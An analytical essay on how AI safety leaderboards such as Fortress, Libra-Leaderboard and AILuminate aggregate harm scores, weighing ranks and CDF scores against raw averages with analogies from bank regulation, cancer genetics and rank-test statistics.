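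Scale AI's *Fortress* tests whether models help with requests related to weapons, terrorism and crime. For each prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains information usable for the crime. Three language models judge each answer, and its harm score is the percentage of questions to which most of them reply yes. The average risk score is the mean harm score over all adversarial prompts, so it already follows the convention that higher means more harm. If a provider's filter blocks a prompt before the model responds, the harm score is 0.

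Scale AI sorts models by this average but prints the score and its margin of error next to the rank, so readers can see how misleading the ranks alone would be. Among the 96 models on the current list, GPT 6.2 Astra is 16th with 13.43 and Claude Fable 5.2 is 26th with 15.60. These ten places amount to 2.2 points, slightly less than the margin of error on the difference (about 2.3, if the two errors are independent). The last two models, one place apart, differ by 11.2 points. Ranks also go out of date as the list grows. In a table of 26 models on the same page, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is first with 12.96, which is only good enough for 13th place among the 96.

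Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, averaged safety scores over 57 datasets for 26 models and then combined the result with a capability score. With both scores between 0 and 1, and higher meaning better, the overall score is

1 − √(((1 − safety)² + (1 − capability)²) ÷ 2)

This score measures how close a model is to perfect safety and capability. A model with 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for capability gets 0.64, while one with 0.7 for each gets 0.70, although both average 0.70. The formula uses no information about other models, so a new entrant can lower a model's rank but can't change its score.

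Averaging safety scores over 57 datasets can still hide a poor result on one of them, even though it involves no ranking. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best safety average, 0.90, equivalent to an average harm score of 0.10. Its harm score was 0.75 on a dataset that tests whether a model can keep its instructions secret from users. If it had failed that test completely, its average harm score would have risen by only 0.004.

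*AILuminate* (2025) presents version 1.0 of a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that gives each AI system one of five grades. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, which allows at most 0.1% of responses to violate the benchmark's rules. The other four are relative and depend on the ratio of the system's violation rate to that of a reference system. A system with a 2% violation rate, compared with a reference at 1%, therefore gets the same grade as a system with a 20% rate compared with a reference at 10%.

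Unlike percentiles, these grades compare each system with a chosen reference system rather than with its competitors, so adding a dangerous new product to the list doesn't make the others look safer. The ratio behind each grade also shows how far a system's rate is from the reference rate, such as ten times higher, although rounding the ratio to a grade loses some of that detail. A later version with a different reference could still change what "Good" means. MLCommons requires publishers to state the benchmark version and to declare results from deprecated versions "obsolete".

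Developers can avoid the problem by reporting rates in their system cards. Anthropic's sandbox figures, for example, don't depend on which other models are in the table.

### Where the worry applies

None of these four safety scoreboards converts answers or models to percentiles or CDF scores before averaging. Other safety benchmarks may do so, since these four are a small part of the field. The closest example in research is the CDF method that Nitsure and colleagues at IBM applied to toxicity scores and other metrics.

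User votes could also bring relative scores into safety ratings. Libra-Leaderboard has a "Safety Arena", where users compare two anonymous answers and vote on which is safer. Li and colleagues meant these votes to count towards the models' safety scores but left them out of the first release because there were too few. If they add them, the safety scores will have the same blind spot as other arena ratings.

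For now, the complaint that ranks hide severe failures applies more to capability leaderboards than to these safety scoreboards. It matters less for capability, because one wrong answer to an exam question is seldom much worse than another. The safety scoreboards lose information about severity mainly because their raw scores have a ceiling. In Fortress an answer can't score above 100%, and AILuminate's violation rate counts each rule-breaking response once, whether it contains a mild insult or working instructions for a bomb.

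## The case that relative scores hide severe failures

The case against relative scores is strongest for tests with no upper limit on the raw score, such as money lost or computers infected. On those tests, a few runs can cause most of the harm, but a relative score gives them almost no weight. A relative score also can't show whether the top-ranked model is safe. Critics can also cite bank regulation and cancer research, where experts chose measures that preserve the size of extreme values.

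### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm per run. Multiplied by the number of runs, it gives the total harm a developer should expect after release. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes harm of 100,000 and each of the others causes harm of 1:

mean harm = (9,999 × 1 + 100,000) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 11

The rare run contributes 10 of the 11 units of mean harm per run. Over a million runs a day, the model would do about 11 million units of harm, and about 100 runs would do 10 million of that. Yet one of n runs can move a mean CDF score by at most 1/n, so in a sample of 10,000 runs the rare run can shift it by no more than 0.0001.

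This matters most when a developer uses the score to choose between fixes. Suppose one fix cuts the harm of each ordinary run from 1 to 0.9 but doesn't prevent the severe failure. Another fix prevents the severe failure, so the run that would have failed severely causes harm of 1, the same as the ordinary runs, which it doesn't change. An evaluator scores both versions against the original model's 10,000 runs, counting ties as half.

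| Version | Mean harm | Mean CDF score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary harm cut by a tenth | 10.9 | 0.0001 |
| Severe failure prevented | 1.0 | 0.49995 |

The first fix removes about 1% of the harm but brings the mean CDF score almost to zero, while the second removes 91% of the harm and barely changes the score. A developer who selected models by mean CDF score would wrongly choose the first fix, and would keep making that mistake as long as ordinary runs could still improve.

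The argument assumes that harms can be added, so that one harm of 100,000 is as bad as 100,000 harms of 1. It also assumes that 100,000 is a meaningful measure of the harm, though not necessarily a precise one. If the true figure were 10,000, the rare run would still do half of the harm, and if it were a million, the rare run would do 99%. Someone who thinks an irreversible disaster is worse than many small harms with the same total would give the rare run even more weight.

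The objection from expected harm is much weaker against leaderboards that average raw scores and rank only the averages, because those averages already include the severe run's score.

### When every model is dangerous

Even when models are ranked by their average scores, one always comes first, however harmful they all are. Suppose a developer is comparing four models and won't release any with an average harm above 1. Multiplying every score by 100 could put all four over that limit, but their ranks wouldn't change.

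| Model | Average harm | Average harm × 100 | Rank in both cases | CDF score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.5 | 50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.9 | 90 | 3 | 0.75 |
| S | 3 | 300 | 4 | 1.00 |

Three of the models pass before the multiplication, but none pass after it, and the model in first place is 20 times over the limit. The ranks, CDF scores and win rates stay the same, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the outcome of any comparison. This would be true even if each model did exactly the same harm on every run, so the argument doesn't depend on rare failures or a heavy tail.

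Relative scores can't show trends either. When an evaluator pools runs from several models and counts ties as half, the mean CDF score is always 0.5, because each win for one run is a loss for another. The mean would stay at 0.5 even if all developers made their models ten times safer, or ten times more dangerous, in a year.

An evaluator can partly fix this by freezing the reference set and scoring next year's models against this year's. In the table, all four multiplied averages are higher than the worst original average, so they would all score 1. The evaluator would learn that the models had become more dangerous, but not by how much. The frozen set also can't show whether the original models were safe.

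An evaluator needs raw scores, not just ranks, to apply a limit on acceptable harm, as MLCommons does for the top grade in AILuminate. Raw scores don't determine that limit, since an average harm of 20 is alarming only if someone has decided that anything above 1 is too much.

### Why bank regulators gave up value-at-risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Under rules from 1996, a bank could base the capital for its trading business on its value-at-risk (VaR). The 99% VaR is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed 99% of the time over a set period, ten days under those rules. It marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins but does not measure how bad they get.

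Banks entered the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 with far too little capital behind their trading, according to *Revised market risk framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the tail mean, mainly because VaR could not capture "tail risk". The second *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) set the level at 97.5%, so banks would average the losses in the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

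It also found that the old approach had encouraged banks to take on such risk. For example, a bank could sell insurance against a market crash that had a 0.5% chance of happening. It would keep the premium nearly every time, and its 99% VaR would hardly change because the crash lay beyond the cut-off.

For the 10,000 runs in the expected-harm example, the 99% quantile is 1 with or without the severe failure. But the average harm of the worst 2.5% (250 runs) is 1 without the severe failure and (249 + 100,000) ÷ 250, or about 401, with it.

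The committee chose 97.5% because expected shortfall at that level captures about as much risk as the 99% VaR. For losses with a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. For a Pareto distribution, expected shortfall is 26% larger than VaR when the tail index is 2, and 63% larger when it is 1.5. The new measure therefore raises capital requirements mainly where the tail is heavy.

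The published BIS standard still requires the 97.5% level, but not every country applies it. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) reports that the European Commission decided in June 2026 to delay the new rules for trading risk until the end of 2029, unless EU governments or the European Parliament veto the delay. The Commission said it was concerned about competition with American and British banks, so the delay isn't evidence against expected shortfall.

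The comparison with AI evaluation is limited because VaR is a quantile expressed in money. A regulator who knows a bank's VaR knows that it could lose, say, $10 million, while a CDF score would show only that the bank was riskier than 80% of its peers. The committee replaced one measure in money with another, so its decision did not address ranks. Critics of relative scores can still argue that if a quantile in dollars gave regulators too little information about the tail, a bank's rank on that quantile would give them even less.

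### How outliers revealed cancer genes

Cancer researchers had a problem closer to finding a bad run, because some genes that promote cancer become extremely active only in tumours with a gene fusion. A fusion occurs when DNA breaks and rejoins in the wrong place, connecting parts of two genes. The "on" switch of a highly active gene can then drive the gene that promotes cancer.

The usual statistical tests compare a gene's average activity in two groups of samples. *Gene Expression Differences in Prostate Cancers between Young and Old Men* explains that a few samples with extreme activity may not change the difference between the averages enough for these tests to detect.

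Scott Tomlins and colleagues at the University of Michigan developed Cancer Outlier Profile Analysis (COPA) to find these genes, and reported the results in 2005 in *Recurrent fusion of TMPRSS2 and ETS transcription factor genes in prostate cancer*. A patent by Tomlins and Arul Chinnaiyan, the European Patent Office's *Recurrent Gene Fusions in Prostate Cancer* (2018), describes the steps:

1. Subtract the gene's median activity from every measurement, so that the median becomes 0.
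2. Divide by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the measurements from their median.
3. Find the 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles of the scaled values for each gene, and rank the genes by them.

The first two steps put all genes on a common scale, as a CDF transform would. But a few extreme values hardly affect the median or the MAD, so the outliers stay far from the other values. Tomlins and Chinnaiyan chose them over the more common mean and standard deviation for this reason.

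The six runs from the introduction show the difference. Five of them score 1 to 5, and the table gives run F's scaled score for three possible raw scores.

| Scaling method | F scores 6 | F scores 1,000 | F scores 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDF score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviations above the mean | 1.34 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| MADs above the median | 1.67 | 664 | 666,664 |

Dividing by the standard deviation hides severe failures almost as much as the CDF score does. An extreme run inflates the standard deviation that the evaluator divides by, so with six runs no score can be more than 2.04 standard deviations above the mean.

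The team applied COPA to 132 datasets containing 10,486 microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a sample, and found several known gene fusions. In one leukaemia dataset, the gene RUNX1T1 had the strongest outlier profile. Its 95th percentile was 20 MADs above its median, and the outliers were exactly the patients with a known fusion of that gene.

In prostate cancer, COPA ranked one of two related genes, ERG and ETV1, among the top ten outliers nine times across seven studies. Laboratory work then traced this to many tumours in which one of the two genes had fused with TMPRSS2, a prostate gene that male hormones switch on. The team examined tissue from 29 cases and found a rearrangement in 23, 16 in ERG and seven in ETV1.

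These fusions were much more common than the failures evaluators look for in safety tests. *Patterns of structural variation define prostate cancer across disease states* later found exactly one fusion from this family of genes in 74 of 143 samples, or 52%. A fusion in one tumour in 10,000 would not have moved even the 95th percentile, so an evaluator using this method would have to look at the maximum or a much higher quantile. The evaluator would also need a unit other than the MAD for tests on which most runs are harmless, because the MAD is 0 and the second step fails if more than half the runs have the same score.

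COPA is also a poor precedent for replacing ranks with raw averages, because comparisons of averages missed these genes. COPA does use ranks, but only after measuring how extreme each gene's outliers are.

### Judging safety by its worst cases

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues more broadly that safety researchers should judge systems by their rare, extreme failures. Most AI research aims to improve average performance, but an excellent average can hide a few extreme errors. When losses have a long tail, Navaie argues, the average doesn't summarise what a safety researcher needs to know. If a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the 0.1% of cases it failed are more informative than the score, because showing that a system is safe requires ruling out such failures.

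Navaie draws on aviation, where engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI researchers can't calculate such a figure because they lack reliable past failure rates and can't list all the ways a model might fail. Navaie instead borrows the principle that safety claims should have stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe. Applying this principle requires a measure of severity, which ranks don't provide.

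The paper's evidence about current practice is thin. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four (40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 69%) reported worst-case or adversarial results. Those four were about robustness or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail), and the other six were about interpretability or training with human feedback. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way.

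Navaie criticises averages in general and mentions ranks only as "benchmark rank" in a list of average-case metrics. The argument therefore also applies to raw averages, although an evaluator who still has the raw scores can look at the worst runs.

Navaie also proposes treating any chance of catastrophe above zero as unacceptable until researchers have analysed it exhaustively. Because that rule requires only a count of catastrophic runs, an evaluator could apply it and still use CDF scores for everything else, provided someone first sets the threshold for a catastrophe on the raw scale.

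### When an extreme score may be a mistake

A single enormous score may be an error. A judge model might misread a transcript, or a script might record cents as dollars. The mistake would dominate the raw average, but a CDF score limits its effect.

But an evaluator who suspects an error can check the score by reading one transcript, which takes little work. Even if there is a 90% chance that the score of 100,000 is wrong and the run really caused harm of 1, the expected mean harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or about 2. That is still double what it would be without the suspicious run.

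Suppose an evaluator has only CDF scores for 200 batches of runs, each ranked separately, and has time to read ten transcripts. The worst run in every batch has a CDF score of 1, so the scores show which run to read first within a batch but not which ten batches need attention. If the evaluator instead scales each batch by its median and MAD, a run at 664 stands out from the runs at 1.67, even when the batches use different units.

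Geneticists also had to choose between discarding outliers and investigating them. According to *mCOPA*, which describes a later version of the method, analysts of gene activity used to remove outliers from their data and rarely explored them. The Michigan team instead tested its outliers in the laboratory. Rogel Cancer Center's *U-M scientists say fused genes trigger the development of prostate cancer* reports that 20 of 22 cases (91%) with high ERG or ETV1 activity showed evidence of a fusion with TMPRSS2. The team had to test the other two to learn that they had no such explanation.

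Bank regulators also worried about outliers. According to the Basel Committee, one advantage of the 97.5% expected shortfall is that it is often less sensitive to extreme observations than the 99% VaR. Expected shortfall keeps the size of the losses and averages them over a larger part of the tail.

Inspection works only if someone does it before using the average. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a score of 100,000 to one run in 1,000. In a test of 10,000 runs, the evaluator would have about ten false alarms and one real failure, and would need to read only eleven transcripts. But until someone read them and corrected the false alarms, the raw average would be about 111 instead of 11.

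## The case that relative scores are more trustworthy than raw ones

Defenders of relative scores distrust the raw numbers behind these objections. Averaging raw scores makes sense only if the size of the gaps between them is meaningful, and a single wrong score can decide the result. Averages also seem easier to rig, because a developer can top a leaderboard by training on fewer of its tasks when the leaderboard averages scores than when it uses win rates. The evidence for these claims is good, but most of it comes from tests where models differ moderately on many tasks. When a model is disastrous on one task, relative scores' insensitivity to large gaps is a weakness.

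### Units, marks and mistakes

Suppose an evaluator measures money lost and files deleted. Model A loses $500 and deletes 2 files, while model B loses $400 and deletes 40. The average of the two numbers is 251 for A and 220 for B, so B looks safer. If the evaluator records the losses in thousands of dollars, the averages become 1.25 and 20.2, and A looks safer. Ranks don't depend on the unit, so B still ranks first on money lost and A on files deleted.

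HELM used win rates because its metrics had different units, but putting scores on a common scale from 0 to 1 doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that some tasks are easier to improve on than others, and an average rewards the easy gains more. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, add that averaging assumes the size of the difference between scores is meaningful, which isn't true for criteria such as interpretability.

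A judge's harm marks may not be evenly spaced, and an 8 need not be twice as harmful as a 4. For ordered categories like these, *Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test* advises against comparing averages. Suppose model A gets marks of 4, 4 and 4 on three tasks, and model B gets 3, 3 and 8, where higher marks mean more harm. B's average is worse, at 4.67 against 4. But if the harm marked 8 would be only a 5 on a scale with even steps, B's average is 3.67 and B is safer. B's win rate is 67% either way, because it is less harmful than A on two of the three tasks. The win rate would still be 67% if the 8 stood for a harm of 100, because it doesn't depend on how much worse than a 4 the 8 is.

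One misjudged run can reverse a comparison of average raw scores, but CDF scores limit its effect. Suppose two models each complete 1,000 runs, with average harms of 1.0 and 1.1. If the judge scores one of the first model's runs as 1,000 instead of 1, that model's average rises to about 2.0, and it wrongly appears more harmful than the second.

### What rank tests detect well

The statistical case for ranks comes from comparing the t-test with Wilcoxon's rank-sum test, which is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test. The t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance. The rank-sum test instead ranks the scores from both groups together and compares the groups' ranks. Statisticians compare the tests by their relative efficiency, the ratio of the sample sizes they need to detect the same small difference equally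 reliably.

If model B's harm scores have the same distribution as model A's, but shifted up by a fixed amount, the efficiency of the Wilcoxon test relative to the t-test is

12σ² × (∫ f(x)² dx)²

where f is the probability density of the scores and σ is their standard deviation. For a normal distribution the integral is 1/(2σ√π), which gives 3/π, or about 0.955. Mood, in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, published this figure in 1954. It means that the Wilcoxon test needs 1,000 runs to do what the t-test does with 955.

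Hodges and Lehmann (1956) proved in *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test* that the Wilcoxon rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864 for detecting a shift, whatever the shape of the distribution. Ranks therefore need at most about 16% more runs than averages. With heavier tails, they often need fewer, because extreme scores make an average vary a lot from sample to sample but hardly affect the ranks. The efficiency is 1.5 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, and it has no upper limit across all distributions.

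These guarantees assume that every run gets worse by the same amount. A model that is ordinary in 99.9% of runs and disastrous in the rest is a different case. Outside pure shifts, as *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains, the Wilcoxon test asks whether a random result from one group is equally likely to be above or below a random result from the other. If B matches A except for one disaster per 1,000 runs, the probability that B's run is the more harmful one is

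0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005

An evaluator would need about 5.2 million runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling this value apart from 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. B would have caused about 5,200 disasters in those runs.

A t-test would need far fewer runs, but one disaster isn't enough for it to establish a difference either. If B has k equally severe disasters, all much larger than anything else in the data, the averages differ by about √k standard errors, however severe the disasters are. One disaster therefore gives a difference of about 1 standard error, short of the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. Four are enough, and B would produce four in about 4,000 runs. An evaluator can still act on one disaster without a significance test, because one confirmed case shows that the model can cause one.

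Rosenblatt and Benjamini (2013), in *Another argument in favour of Wilcoxon's signed rank test*, worked out the efficiency when only some observations differ. In a comparison of two models, each observation could be the difference between their harm scores on one task. Most observations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a small share follow another normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. As that share shrinks towards zero, the efficiency of the signed-rank test (Wilcoxon's test for paired data) relative to the t-test is

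(3/μ²) × [2Φ(μ/√(1 + s²)) − 1]²

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. The published formula has a 9 in place of the 3, but the variances in the paper's own proof give 3, and only 3 reproduces the familiar 3/π when s is 1 and μ is small. With s = 1, the efficiency falls quickly as the affected cases become more extreme:

| Mean of the affected cases (μ) | Efficiency of the signed-rank test |
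|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.955 |
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.03 |

The rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test is never more than 3/μ², so it approaches zero as the disasters get worse. At μ = 10, the rank test needs about 33 times as many observations as the t-test.

By the same formula, ranks are more efficient when the affected cases all differ from the rest by about the same small amount, and the efficiency can then reach 1.91. In a brain-imaging study that Rosenblatt and Benjamini cite, the signed-rank test classified 11,817 of 27,401 brain locations as active, while the t-test classified 11,037. An evaluator looking for a small, uniform change in a minority of runs could reasonably prefer ranks.

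Other rank-based methods focus on the largest differences. Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, found both the t-test and the signed-rank test "grossly suboptimal" when the share of affected observations is much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of observations (about 3% for n = 1,000). One of their alternatives, the tail-run test, sorts the differences between models A and B by size, ignoring the sign, and counts how many of the largest favour the same model before one favours the other. If the models are equally harmful, each difference is equally likely to favour either one, so the probability that the seven largest all favour A is only 1/128.

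*Confidence Intervals for Uncommon but Dramatic Responses to Treatment* (2007) describes rank tests from medicine in which the ranks stay nearly flat for low responses and then rise steeply. These tests are much more powerful than ordinary rank tests when only a few patients respond dramatically. Defenders of relative scores can therefore argue that the problem is giving every rank equal weight. But steeply rising ranks still can't distinguish a worst run of 1.2 from one of 10,000 if the order is the same.

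### Rigging a leaderboard by training on its tasks

A recent argument for win rates is that they make cheating harder. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. A developer who trains a model on a task's test questions moves it up that task's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order. This is equivalent to what voting theorists call shift bribery, where someone pays voters to move a favoured candidate up their ballots.

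The team proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, because the team found exact answers for two real benchmarks, and the whole analysis took about two hours on a laptop.

Their measure is the smallest number of tasks on which a developer must train a given model to put it first. They assumed that the model would then get a perfect score on those tasks and its old score on the rest, and they repeated the calculation for every model. For the median model, the results were as follows:

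| Scoring rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |

MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning problems. Under pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks.

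Win rates are harder to rig than raw scores. Suppose the leader scores 0.70 on each of 24 tasks and beats 95% of models on each, while a mediocre model scores 0.50 and beats half of them. Training on a task puts the mediocre model 0.30 ahead of the leader there in raw score, but only about 0.05 ahead in win rate, because the leader already beats nearly everyone. On every other task, the mediocre model trails by 0.20 in raw score and 0.45 in win rate. To catch up, it would have to be trained on 10 tasks if models are ranked by average score, and on 22 if they are ranked by win rate.

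The advantage also holds for strong models, whose developers have the most to gain from cheating. Among the quarter of models with the highest averages, the median count on MMLU was 21 subjects under the win rate and 6.5 under the arithmetic mean. On BIG-Bench Hard it was 18 tasks against 9. The team also divided each model's count by roughly the number of tasks it would need if every task offered an average gain. The resulting ratio was still clearly higher under the win rate on MMLU (0.90 against 0.57), but the difference was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard (0.92 against 0.81). Most of the gap on BIG-Bench Hard therefore comes from how far behind a typical model is, as in the example, and less from a few tasks with unusually large gains.

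Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the cheat. Leaked test questions may raise a score only partly, and training on them can make a model worse at other tasks. Real developers might therefore need more tasks than estimated here under any of the four rules.

### Rigging a leaderboard by adding models

Perlitz and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, calling the mean win rate "unreliable and gameable". They meant a different kind of gaming, in which a developer adds models to the leaderboard without changing the existing models' scores.

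In one example, where higher scores are better, one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tasks and a second scores 12, 12 and 8. The second model has the better average, 10.67 to 10, and wins two of the three tasks. The first model's developer then adds a weaker version that scores 9, 9 and 9. The first model beats it on all three tasks and the second on only two, so both now have a mean win rate of 67%. Adding another copy of the weaker version puts the first model ahead, 78% to 67%, although neither model's average has changed.

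Developers can do this without meaning to, since they often release several sizes of the same model. Perlitz and colleagues found an example in HELM, where davinci2 and Cohere XXL swapped the top two places depending on whether the list included the smaller Cohere Medium.

The two findings are compatible because Gordienko and colleagues change one model's scores and keep the list of models fixed, while Perlitz and colleagues change the list and keep the scores fixed. Win rates are harder to rig than averages by training on tasks, but unlike averages, they can be rigged by adding models.

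Zhang and Hardt measured how much a ranking can depend on which models are included. For each of eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models, then searched the rest for the additions that would change this order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of this top-fifth ranking or more. HELM's accuracy ranking has 67 models, so this would mean a move of six places or more within its top 13. These are worst cases chosen by an algorithm, but smaller changes to the list can also affect the order. *Beyond Arrow* ranked models on MMLU by their average rank for accuracy, speed and output length. On 44 of the 57 subjects, it found a case in which adding one model reversed the order of two others.

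In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that can be adapted to benchmarks. Suppose a method combines rankings from several tasks, can handle every possible set of rankings, and ranks one model above another whenever it places higher on every task. The method must then either let one task determine the result or let the order of two models depend on how other models perform. With mean win rates, the order depends on the other models. An evaluator can avoid this dependence by comparing every model with the same fixed set of models, or reduce it by limiting how many models each developer can enter.

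Limiting each account to one entry would only slightly weaken protection against training on tasks. When Gordienko and colleagues kept only the best model from each of the 718 accounts with BIG-Bench Hard entries, the median fell from 22 tasks to 21 under the win rate and stayed at 13 under the average. A developer could still open several accounts.

Averages are unstable too, which supports the defenders' complaint about scales. Zhang and Hardt took seven benchmarks that average scores and simulated replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task but keeps their order, so it wouldn't affect a win rate. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, one of the top 100 models could move about 45 places even when every task kept at least half of its original answers. An average therefore depends on how widely the models' scores vary on each task, which may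 be unrelated to the task's importance.

### Resistance to rigging and insensitivity to disasters

The property that protects win rates from rigging also hides a severe failure on a single task. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, model B ranked first by win rate because it won 99 of them, even though one catastrophic run made its average harm ten times model A's.

Gordienko and colleagues' measure can also be applied to B. B's developer would have to train on one task to top the ranking by average harm, but on none to top the ranking by win rate, because B already beats its rivals on nearly every task. The win rate is hard to rig for a model that is mediocre on most tasks, because that model would have to overtake its rivals on many of them.

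A single task out of m can change a model's mean win rate by at most 1/m, whether the change is a faked improvement or a real catastrophe. The arithmetic mean has the same limit on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, where scores lie between 0 and 1. It has no such limit on an open-ended harm scale, so an average on that scale may be much easier to rig than these experiments suggest. B's developer, for example, could remove about nine-tenths of the model's measured harm by training on one task.

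Changing the scale can't fully resolve this conflict. If one disaster can ruin a model's score, a developer can rescue the score by hiding that disaster. An evaluator who wants the score to reflect disasters has to prevent cheating in some other way, such as keeping the test tasks secret or testing the model on new versions of the task it failed. If the developer has really fixed the problem, the model should be safe on those versions too.

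## The case for keeping CDF scores and changing the summary

Some researchers keep CDF scores but replace the plain average with a summary that gives the worst outputs more weight. The most developed example, the IBM benchmark by Nitsure and colleagues, ranked a model with many poor outputs near the bottom, whereas a win rate had ranked it in the middle. But the method can miss a single catastrophe among a thousand runs, and no summary of CDF scores can show how bad that catastrophe was.

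### One score from eight metrics

Nitsure and colleagues compared how 12 language models answered 5,000 instructions. Eight automatic metrics, such as BLEU, measured how well each answer matched the expected one. Higher scores are better here, so a CDF score near 0 marks one of the worst answers.

The team pooled all 60,000 answers to calculate the CDF scores, then combined each answer's eight scores, u₁ to u₈, into a weighted geometric mean:

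R = u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × u₈^w₈

The weights w₁ to w₈ add up to 1, so with equal weights each is 1/8. Suppose an answer is the worst of the 60,000 on one metric and the best on the other seven. Its CDF scores are 1/60,000 and seven 1s, which gives

geometric mean = (1/60,000)^(1/8) ≈ 0.25

arithmetic mean = (1/60,000 + 7) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.875

If the metrics were unrelated, only about one answer in 40,000 would have an arithmetic mean above 0.875, so this answer would count as one of the best in the pool by that measure. About one in seven would have a geometric mean below 0.25, so it is a poor answer by geometric mean. Roughly 8,600 answers would still have a lower geometric mean, even though this answer is the worst of all on one metric.

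The one-in-seven figure comes from Fisher's method for combining significance tests. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. When there is no effect, p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, like CDF scores. Fisher combined k independent p-values by adding their logarithms:

X² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

When there is no effect, X² has a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. With CDF scores in place of p-values, X² equals −2k ln R. The answer above has an X² of 22.0, and a chi-squared variable with 16 degrees of freedom exceeds that about 14% of the time.

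The logarithm stretches the bad end of the scale. If the answer were second-worst on its bad metric instead of worst, R would rise from 0.253 to 0.276, while moving up one place in the middle of the pool would barely change it. But the step between the two worst answers is the same size whether the worst is slightly or much worse than the other.

The formula also works only if higher scores are better, so an evaluator has to reverse harm scores, where 1 is the most harmful result, before applying it. Otherwise, an output that was worst on one metric and best on seven would score 0.00007, almost the safest score possible.

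### Comparing tail means at every level

Each model now has 5,000 combined scores, and the team compares them by stochastic dominance. Model X has first-order dominance over model Y if every quantile of X's scores is at least as high as the same quantile of Y's. Anyone who prefers higher scores would then prefer X. Second-order dominance requires only that X's tail mean, the average of a given fraction of its lowest scores, is at least as high as Y's for every fraction up to the whole set. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk would then prefer X.

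Suppose X scores 0.5 on four outputs and Y scores 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Neither has first-order dominance, because X has the better worst output and Y the better best one. But X has second-order dominance:

| Outputs averaged | X's tail mean | Y's tail mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worst one | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Worst two | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Worst three | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All four | 0.5 | 0.475 |

Real models often cross somewhere, so that neither dominates at every level. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how far X is from dominating Y. Let G(p) be the tail mean of the worst share p of a model's outputs, multiplied by p. The violation ratio is

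ε(X, Y) = ∫ max(G_Y(p) − G_X(p), 0)² dp ÷ ∫ (G_Y(p) − G_X(p))² dp

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. The team averages each model's ratios against all the others and tests whether the differences between models could be due to chance, using 1,000 random resamples of the data. A Borda count then turns the results of the pairwise tests into a ranking. As with win rates, this ranking can depend on which other models are in the pool.

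The ratio gives little weight to very rare failures, because G multiplies each tail mean by p. A gap of 0.2 between the models' overall means enters the formula as 0.2, but the same gap between the means of their worst 1% of outputs enters as 0.002. After squaring, the second gap counts 10,000 times less, and the worst 1% also makes up only a hundredth of the range of integration. An evaluator worried about rare failures could limit the integral to small values of p, or compare the tail means directly.

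### Flan-T5 and the ChatGPT ranking

Flan-T5 ranked sixth of 12 models by mean win rate on the combined scores, but 11th by first-order dominance and last by second-order dominance. Nitsure and colleagues cite this to support their objection to win rates.

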